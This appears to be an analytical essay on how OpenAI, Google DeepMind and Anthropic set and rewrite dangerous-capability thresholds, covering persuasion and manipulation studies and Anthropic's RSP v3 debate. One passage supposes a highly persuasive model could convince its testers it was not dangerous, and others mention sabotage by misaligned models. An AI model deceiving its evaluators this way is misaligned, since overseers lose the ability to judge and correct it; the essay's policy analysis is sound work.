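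Researchers can test for Medium by showing some people a model's article and others a journalist's, then comparing how far each group's opinions move. There is no similar test for High. OpenAI did not say who counts as a country-wide change agent, but presumably it meant someone like a famous politician or campaigner. These people owe much of their influence to their reputation, organization and audience size, so they might be no more persuasive than anyone else in an anonymous chat with a stranger.

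To test for the Critical level, researchers would have to talk people into harming their own interests, which would be unethical if the stakes were high enough to matter. The level is easy to rule out, though, because it requires a model to convince "almost anyone", so an experiment in which a fair number of people refuse is enough. OpenAI's 2023 cyber threshold had a similar fault because it required exploits for "all" software.

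### How OpenAI rated its models

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* rates the model low in three of the four risk categories and "borderline medium" in persuasion. OpenAI had compared GPT-4o's articles and chatbots on political topics with articles by professional writers. DT Next's *Latest AI model poses medium risk for political persuasion via text* quotes the finding that GPT-4o was not more persuasive overall but did better in three of 12 comparisons. Under thresholds OpenAI had registered in advance, text was barely rated Medium. Voice was rated Low because GPT-4o's audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as human clips did, and its spoken conversations 65% as much.

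In December 2024, OpenAI also rated o1 Medium for persuasion. It found o1's arguments about as persuasive as human-written text on the same topics, but no better than those of top human writers. OpenAI seems to have used those writers as a stand-in for the change agent, though the beta never equated the two.

OpenAI also ranked its models against human replies on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. GPT-3.5 ranked at the 38th percentile, and o1 reached the high 80s. These rankings are useful evidence about Medium but not about High, because almost nobody on the forum is a national figure. A model could beat 99% of the replies without showing that it was as persuasive as a national figure.

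*OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit* reports that OpenAI responded to the Medium rating with "heightened monitoring and detection". Under the beta framework, a High rating could have blocked release.

### OpenAI's reasons and its critics

In April 2025 OpenAI gave three reasons for removing persuasion from the framework. It already prohibited people from using its products to manipulate political views, and it would keep investigating misuse such as influence operations. It also thought many of the problems needed a response from society, such as the laws it was supporting in Florida and California on tracing AI-generated content. Finally, persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which was thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

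The last reason is the most important, but the definition had hardly changed. In 2023 OpenAI had defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or "the severe harm or death of many individuals", and had included persuasion under that definition. OpenAI did not say whether it had changed its mind about what persuasion could do or was applying the definition more strictly.

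The beta framework grouped tests for deception and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access or information) with persuasion. The new framework mentions deception and social engineering under its research categories, but persuasion did not become a research category.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, could find only one technical ground for the removal, the new requirement that a tracked harm be "instantaneous or irremediable". He saw some sense in this requirement, because people have less need to prepare for a harm they can repair later. But he argued that persuasion may be hard to reverse because the people it has persuaded no longer want to reverse it. A model at the Critical level could presumably convince its testers that it wasn't Critical. He accepted that OpenAI could handle Medium risks elsewhere, but not the two upper levels.

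Goldman and Kahn (2025) collected other reactions in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, said OpenAI was ignoring context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as their models were "inching up" on them. But an anonymous AI safety researcher found the change reasonable, saying persuasion was hard to evaluate before release and more ambiguous than help with a weapon. His defense is better than OpenAI's, because the High and Critical levels had no test.

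### AI against champion debaters

Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute have since shown that much of the capability can be measured. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations, held between October 2025 and May 2026.

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with a person or an AI system, without telling them which. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and afterwards participants rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics. The researchers instructed all the AI persuaders, which included models from OpenAI,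 Anthropic, Google and xAI, to rely on information.

The 56 elite debaters who served as human persuaders included four world champions. They chose the proposals they thought they could argue best and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The best performers won prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Shift compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
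| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead was measured within one experiment, so it isn't exactly comparable with the others. The AI's lead over the debaters before coaching, measured the same way, was 6.0 points. The coaching let them practice against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place, but their improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

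The AI's advantage came from speed. It wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters. The limit also cut the AI's checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at spotting false claims.

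In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from a company that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was about three times as large, but this ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more reliable, with a 95% interval from 11.3 to 18.1.

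### Between Medium and High

These results put leading models well past the 2023 description of Medium. One of OpenAI's examples for that level was a conversation with "a typical randomly-assigned individual". The first row of the table measures almost exactly that, and the AI moved people nearly three times as far as the human persuaders did.

Whether the models reach High depends on what High means. If it means beating the best human persuaders, as OpenAI's comment on o1 suggests, there is a good case that the models reach it in text conversations. If it means having the influence of a national leader, the experiment can't show whether they do. The models are far from Critical. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, which is impressive but well short of "almost anyone". Giving away part of a £1 bonus is also a very weak test of whether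 people will act against their own interest.

The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new decision about donating.

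If 5% of a country's voters had one such conversation and responded as the participants did, average opinion across the country would move by about 0.65 points the next day, but by only about 0.1 points several months later. A shift of 0.65 points could matter in a close vote. The timing of the conversations therefore complicates OpenAI's requirement that harm be irremediable, because an election result stands for years even if voters change their minds within months.

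Reaching those voters is the harder problem for a campaign. A million 14-minute conversations would take about 130 people working full-time for a year, and AI removes that staffing limit. But the campaign still has to find a million people willing to chat about policy for 14 minutes, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants. Rival campaigns can use AI too. Attitudes to a policy may also be easier to change than votes. The participants had no relationship with the persuader and heard nobody argue the other side.

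Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots each week, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the developers could tilt public debates by choosing which positions their models will argue for. A developer that did this would be the closest match to a country-wide change agent, and OpenAI's restrictions on its customers can't address that risk.

### Google DeepMind adds a manipulation threshold

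Five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added a Critical Capability Level (CCL) for "harmful manipulation". Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) described it as a new category for models persuasive enough to change users' beliefs. A model reaches the CCL if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this would reasonably be expected to cause additional harm "at severe scale".

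Google DeepMind called the level exploratory, and its wording is vague about how much change counts as substantial. But it improves on OpenAI's in one respect, because it requires a change in particular contexts over the course of a conversation, which researchers can measure. Google also agreed with OpenAI that society can defend itself against manipulation, and added that the harm would come relatively slowly. Google used these points to argue against very costly security for the model's weights, while OpenAI had used society's role to justify having no threshold.

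King (2026), *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, describes nine studies that Google ran with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. Google told its models to manipulate participants in simulated investment decisions, choices about dietary supplements and other subjects, and compared the results with those of a group that had no AI. The models were least effective on health, and success on one subject did not predict success on another, so a single persuasion score could be misleading. King cautions that behavior in a controlled study may not predict behavior elsewhere, and doesn't say what result would put a model at the CCL. Google has tested Gemini 3 Pro for manipulation but has not reported that the model reached the CCL.

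Google distinguishes manipulation, which exploits people's emotional or cognitive weaknesses, from persuasion by facts and evidence. Hackenburg and colleagues mostly tested the latter, so their results don't show that a model has reached Google's CCL for manipulation. But the distinction is less reassuring if people can't tell which of a model's factual claims are false.

OpenAI has since returned to the subject in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with European and Californian rules. Harmful manipulation is the only one of the framework's four risk categories without capability tiers. OpenAI says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess this risk, and that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

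### Whether the removal was justified

The vagueness of High and Critical was a reason to rewrite them, but not to remove the whole persuasion category, because OpenAI had already tested for Medium against thresholds it set in advance. It could have kept comparing its models with professional persuaders while it looked for a better definition of High.

The stronger argument for removing the threshold is that the risk was low. OpenAI's models were roughly as persuasive as ordinary people in early 2025, and later evidence that persuasive effects fade suggests that even much better persuaders are some way from causing a catastrophe through conversation alone. Safeguards would also be unusually disruptive, since a filter that blocked persuasive arguments would block much legitimate writing. If OpenAI had kept the old rule, which rated a model High if it beat top human persuaders, it might have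 had to hold back models in 2026 over a danger that still looked modest. OpenAI was therefore right to stop treating persuasion as a reason to block a release.

But low risk today is a weak reason to stop tracking a capability that is improving. When OpenAI rewrote the framework, none of its models had reached High in biology or cybersecurity either, but it kept those thresholds because it expected later models to reach them. Persuasion had been GPT-4o's highest-rated category. OpenAI could have made it a research category, published test results with each major model, and taken stronger measures only if it found evidence of lasting effects or successful large-scale manipulation. Instead, it left outside researchers to find out when its models had surpassed the best human debaters.

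## What miscalibration implies for rewriting thresholds

The companies have rewritten nearly all of their first thresholds, often after finding that a threshold was in the wrong place or hard to apply. When a threshold doesn't work as intended, the fault may lie in the test, the trigger rule or the promised response. Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026 is the most disputed. The company had found it hard to tell whether its models had crossed a threshold, and it responded partly by promising to do less when they did. There is a good case for promising less where one company cannot provide the safeguards alone, but that case would be the same if it were easy to tell when a model had crossed a threshold.

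### Five possible repairs

Anyone who cites a misfire as a reason to rewrite a framework has to show that it was an error, identify the part of the framework that caused it, and show that the change would fix that part without doing more damage elsewhere. Some cases fail the first requirement. Anthropic's activation of ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4, for example, was a sound decision given the evidence at the time, even though the model was probably below the threshold. That case is a reason to improve the tests, but not to raise the threshold or weaken the response.

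Where there was an error, the kind of error points to a repair:

| What went wrong | Example | Repair it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold describes an ability that isn't dangerous | Anthropic's 2023 autonomy tasks | Move the threshold |
| The test can't tell whether a model has the ability | Anthropic's 5× uplift bar, which nobody could reach | Replace the proxy test |
| The company treats similar evidence differently | OpenAI's o3 and ChatGPT agent | Change the trigger rule |
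| The company has too little time to prepare | OpenAI's few months between High and Critical in cyber | Add an earlier alert |
| The response is impossible for one company, or leaves out the dangerous activity | Anthropic's protection against state attackers; OpenAI's unmonitored tests | Change what crossing obliges the company to do |

Moving a threshold can include rewording a vague one or writing a missing one, as with Anthropic and cyber.

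Moving a threshold to compensate for a flawed test can hide the flaw. Suppose a test makes models look twice as capable as they are, and the company doubles the threshold instead of fixing the test. The two mistakes cancel out until someone improves the test. After that, the safeguards don't apply until a model is twice as capable as the company originally intended.

Anthropic reviewed its first year under the RSP in October 2024 and found four shortfalls. It finished one round of tests three days late and replaced its autonomy tasks without amending the policy. Some tests left out basic methods, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, and the tests in one domain weren't designed to provide the promised sixfold buffer. All four were faults in testing, and none was evidence that a threshold was in the wrong place. Anthropic did move its autonomy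 threshold in the accompanying policy revision, but for other reasons.

### What the companies changed

OpenAI's obligations changed little when it went from four levels to two in April 2025, because it could already release a Low or Medium model without new safeguards. It wanted each remaining level to correspond to specific commitments. That principle is sensible, but OpenAI could also have satisfied it by attaching a duty to Medium, such as starting work on the safeguards for High. OpenAI's best defense for releasing o3 without the full set of High safeguards was that they took time to build. An earlier alert would fix that problem, and Medium could have provided one if OpenAI had kept it.

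Google DeepMind already had alert thresholds, and in 2026 it added another tier below its main levels.

Anthropic kept capability thresholds in version 3.0 but separated its own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the company had described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept risks "below acceptable levels". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has two columns instead:

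| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more dangerous |
| Novel chemical and biological weapons | ASL-3-strength protections over more kinds of use, and advice to policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced groups, probably with security that can resist state attackers |
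| Misaligned models in high-stakes settings | Regular reports on capabilities, behavior and monitoring | A strong argument that the models won't carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
| Automated research | Security research, logs of all critical AI development, and alignment tests | Strong arguments covering state attackers, company insiders and the models themselves |

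Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendations in the first and third rows, but doesn't guarantee it. It makes no such forecast for the second and fourth, where the recommendations call for protection against states. The rewrite therefore left the existing safeguards unchanged and weakened the commitments that would have applied at the next level up.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors strengthen theirs, or if it has a clear lead. The exception that let Anthropic lower its safeguards had already grown before this change. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer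 close to causing a global catastrophe. By the second version, a competitor only had to be about to pass a threshold without equivalent protection.

Anthropic then revised the policy four times in less than five months. It released the last of these revisions, version 3.4, on 8 July 2026 and still listed it as the latest in mid-November. Apart from the changes to the biology and AI research thresholds, the revisions mostly concern who checks the company's reasoning. In April Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request outside reviews. In July it promised to disclose every redaction in its public reports, but stopped promising all regular staff the fully unredacted version, which now goes to at least 200 employees. OpenAI had not finished the rewrite it had promised when it declared Astra Critical in September.

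### Karnofsky's case for changing the response

Holden Karnofsky led the development of version 3.0. He had worked with METR on the original idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023, before he joined Anthropic, so he was partly criticizing his own design.

Karnofsky's first argument is that a company can lose the ability to show that a risk is low well before it can show that the risk is high. In 2023 he had imagined a single threshold that a company would reach early enough to avoid imposing much risk, but late enough that the evidence would persuade governments to act. In May 2025, however, Anthropic could no longer make a good case that its biological risk was low, and nine months later it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects such gaps to last a long time. A company that paused during one would have little evidence to convince anybody else, and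 he thought it would look alarmist while its competitors carried on.

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues shows roughly how wide the gap is. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of a beginner's odds of success, and about a 5% chance of a false alarm if the models didn't help. If a company initially saw a 5% chance that its model triples the odds, a positive result would raise that to about 43%. In the first section's invented example, that is more than enough to justify a filter, and even a halt in training, yet a skeptical government could still think the model was probably harmless. A second, independent positive trial would raise the probability to about 92%, but by then the company would have released newer models.

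Karnofsky's second argument is about honesty. If Anthropic had declared that a model met its 2025 threshold for helping state weapons programs or for dramatically accelerating AI research, the policy would have required it to slow down or pause even if other developers did not. He felt enormous pressure for the company to conclude that its models lacked these abilities, or that its safeguards were on track. He did not think it had made unreasonable decisions, but he did not want its judgment to depend on resisting that pressure.

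The third argument is that Anthropic could not meet the requirements by itself. Its leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross both thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to protect the weights against states in that time without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down nearly as much. Anthropic cites a RAND report that says the highest level of security is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from national security agencies.

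He also thought the impossible target had made preparation worse. The ASL-3 classifiers required many teams to cooperate, and staff managed it because the goal was difficult but achievable. When they turned to ASL-4, the urgency disappeared. They could either gamble on long shots, or improve security a little at a time and hope the deadline was far away.

Version 3.0 therefore introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that Anthropic grades itself on but doesn't treat as binding. By early April Anthropic had met two of these goals by launching its "moonshot" security research projects and finishing an internal report on how its data retention policies affect its safeguards. The first goal was only to start the projects, so meeting it is little evidence of whether the Roadmap can replace a requirement to finish something.

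### The critics' reply

Some of the reaction was about broken promises. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi thought it was honest of Anthropic to announce the change before a model made it necessary, but argued that people had relied on the old commitments. He quotes an earlier exchange in which Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Hubinger later said he had meant only that the policy stated where the lines were, not that they would never change. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, reported that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance.

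This is a good reason to trust Anthropic's next promise less. It is a weaker objection to the content of the new policy, and Habryka himself called the old one "obviously unworkable".

Other critics on LessWrong argued that if nobody can tell whether a model is dangerous, that is a reason to find better tests or assume the worst, not to remove the consequence of crossing a threshold. One commenter wanted at least one company to remain committed to proving that its risks were low, because otherwise releasing models without that proof would come to seem normal.

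The critics are right about inexpensive safeguards, and Anthropic already does what they recommend. It treats its models as having crossed the threshold for known biological weapons unless it has compelling evidence that they haven't. This policy has worked despite ambiguity because the safeguards exist and cost little to extend.

A pause is different, because in the invented example it was worthwhile only above a 20% probability of danger. A rule that required a pause whenever Anthropic couldn't rule out danger would require one even at 2% or 3%. Better tests would help, but laboratory trials finish too late to settle the status of a new model. The critics therefore don't fully answer the objection that a cautious default would stop the company too often.

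Karnofsky's arguments also differ in how much they prove. The third, about acting alone, is enough by itself to justify changing the response. Suppose halting does 10 units of harm and, if the model is dangerous, prevents 50 when every leading company halts but only 5 when the others continue. A company that halts alone then does more harm than it prevents even if the model is certainly dangerous, so removing the ambiguity would not change the result. If every leading company halts, the trigger returns to a 20% chance that the model is dangerous.

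The calculation supports a conditional promise more than no promise, and Anthropic made two conditional promises. The first applies if a model crosses Anthropic's AI research threshold and Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Anthropic will then delay its model until it can make a strong safety argument or loses its lead. The second is to match its competitors' overall level of protection if all of them can show that they have contained the catastrophic risk. Neither promise applies to a model that crosses only a biology threshold, and both depend on what Anthropic can find out about its competitors.

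Critics can also dispute the 5 units. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted collective action, which would make its benefit larger than the direct effect of stopping one company. Karnofsky agrees this could happen in some circumstances but thought the politics of early 2026 made it unlikely. They disagree about how governments and competitors would react, which tests of the model can't settle.

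The argument about honesty depends on how much the pressure distorts a company's conclusions. Suppose a strict response averts 50 units of harm, a mild one averts 20, and the safeguards cost nothing. If the company always admits a crossing when the response is mild, the strict policy still averts more harm as long as the company admits more than 40% of real crossings under it. Karnofsky's own view that Anthropic had not made unreasonable calls suggests that the distortion had not been nearly that bad, though the company had never faced a clear crossing of its upper thresholds.

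Milder consequences for crossing a threshold may not remove the distortion either. In its staff survey about Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied more risk. It had already committed to the safeguards that a crossing would have required, so fear of a pause can't easily explain this choice. A company may prefer good news about its product. If so, changing who decides whether a threshold has been crossed is a better fix than making the consequences milder.

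Both sides also gave little attention to responses stronger than a report but weaker than a pause. Anthropic has since taken two such measures voluntarily, limiting Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations and delaying a later model by six weeks. It could promise measures like these at the higher thresholds without promising to stop indefinitely. Williams and Freund suggest other modest commitments, such as minimum staffing for the Roadmap's safety goals and board approval before the release of a sufficiently capable model.

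### Proposals to reduce the error

Some critics would replace capability thresholds with limits on risk. The essay *responsible scaling policies are risk management done wrong*, written before version 3.0, argued that companies would do better to start from existing frameworks for managing AI risk, and proposed checking whether the policies were consistent with reasonable levels of risk. A risk limit would make companies say how much danger they accept, which none of the first policies stated as a number. But as with the limits proposed for autonomous replication, a company would still have to estimate how much harm a model's abilities would lead to. A risk limit is more useful for setting a capability threshold than for replacing one, because the company then makes the estimate once, in public, before it has a model to release.

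Anthropic has moved partway toward judging risk directly. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, where it must assess the overall risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. If the decision to proceed relies heavily on the risks that other developers would create anyway, the board and the Trust must approve the report. However, the policy sets no maximum level of risk, so Anthropic could report almost any level and still conclude that the benefits outweighed it.

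A fixed human baseline addresses the narrower problem that a dangerous model can look harmless next to another dangerous model. In its current threshold for novel weapons, Anthropic compares a team using the model with a team in a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. In the footnotes, Anthropic also describes the team as having millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programs, and estimates that the "small number" of specialists it would otherwise need to recruit from is in the hundreds. These details make two assessors more likely to imagine the same experiment.

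Nobody can recreate the conditions of 2023 for a new control group, but a company could record how a control group performs now and compare later models with those results. This would work better for tasks whose difficulty doesn't change, such as growing cells, than for breaking into computer systems, whose owners keep fixing flaws.

Scheduled reviews would keep thresholds up to date, but short intervals have drawbacks. Anthropic's original three-month testing schedule pushed its teams to test frequently rather than thoroughly, so in 2024 it extended the interval to six months. In March 2025 it also promised to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. That review happens only after a model reaches a threshold, so a threshold set too high never prompts one. A fixed annual review would include those thresholds too.

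### Who decides that a model has crossed

Of the proposals, having outsiders decide best answers Karnofsky's worry about pressure. An assessor who doesn't lose money from a pause has less reason to read an ambiguous result as reassuring. Anthropic agrees in principle, and wrote that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are good enough.

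The requirements in place by late 2026 were much weaker. Anthropic must get a full outside review only if it concludes that a model has crossed its AI research threshold and that the public Risk Report omits information a safety researcher would need. Anthropic's own officers, board or Trust judge both conditions, so the mandatory review begins after the company has made the most important judgment. The reviewer then has 30 days to comment publicly on the company's reasoning, its redactions and any disagreements. The reviewer cannot block a release, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer keep the final decision.

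Reviews can also happen earlier. METR's critical review of the automated research section in an Anthropic report was a pilot, and the Trust can now ask for others. About once a year, a third party also checks whether Anthropic has followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were correct. OpenAI has agreed to give four organizations access to its internal models and systems, though none of their announced assignments includes deciding whether a model is High or Critical in cybersecurity. Government institutes in the United States and Britain test models before release, but the companies still assign the labels themselves.

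Karnofsky defends the late requirement by arguing that few organizations have the expertise, and that many of the qualified ones have social ties to Anthropic's staff or might receive donations from them. He adds that an unreasonable reviewer could damage the company with claims it couldn't rebut without revealing secrets. Williams and Freund accept that suitable reviewers may be scarce but think Anthropic could help create them by committing to work with them.

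Outside assessors would still face the same ambiguous tests. A different panel might have placed Claude Mythos 5 on the other side of the novel-weapons threshold without being any more accurate. To avoid replacing the company's unexplained judgment with their own, assessors also need a trigger rule, such as a stated probability above which a model counts as having crossed the threshold.

### Which mistakes companies correct

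Incentives will probably lead companies to raise thresholds more readily than they lower them. A company whose threshold triggers too early pays for the safeguards and hears complaints from customers. If the threshold triggers too late, most of the harm falls on other people, and the company may not learn of it.

The record partly fits this pattern. Anthropic dropped its autonomy threshold about four months before one of its models would probably have met it. It revised its threshold for novel weapons on 26 May 2026, and in June it judged that Mythos 5 was just below the revised threshold. Google recalibrated its biology alert after Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered it.

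Anthropic also changed the preparations it had promised shortly before it first needed ASL-3. In March 2025 it withdrew its commitment to define tests for the next safety level in advance because, it said, thresholds don't fall naturally into levels. In May, the month it activated ASL-3, it narrowed the security standard to exclude attacks by any sophisticated insider. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that a biological catastrophe would require many people to have an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak than from an employee who stole it.

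That reasoning is plausible, and so were the explanations for most of the other changes. People also learn the most about a threshold as a model approaches it, so an honest company would make many of its revisions then. We can't tell from the dates alone whether a company changed a threshold because it had learned something or because the change was convenient. Scheduled reviews would help, because a company couldn't then choose to revisit a threshold only when it was about to become burdensome.

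OpenAI, however, has made its rules stricter without an incident forcing it to. In 2025, before any of its models was close, it lowered its Critical threshold for cyber exploits from "all" software projects to "many" critical systems. It also moved the requirement to protect against misbehaving models from Critical down to High.

After harm occurred, companies mostly responded to late thresholds by adding safeguards rather than changing the thresholds. OpenAI extended its monitoring to far more of its tests after the Hugging Face intrusion, and Anthropic restricted its models' hacking abilities after the misuse of 2025. These improvements came faster than most policy revisions. But Anthropic still had no cyber threshold a year after disclosing the espionage campaign, so whether it restricts its next model in the same way depends on its judgment at the time.
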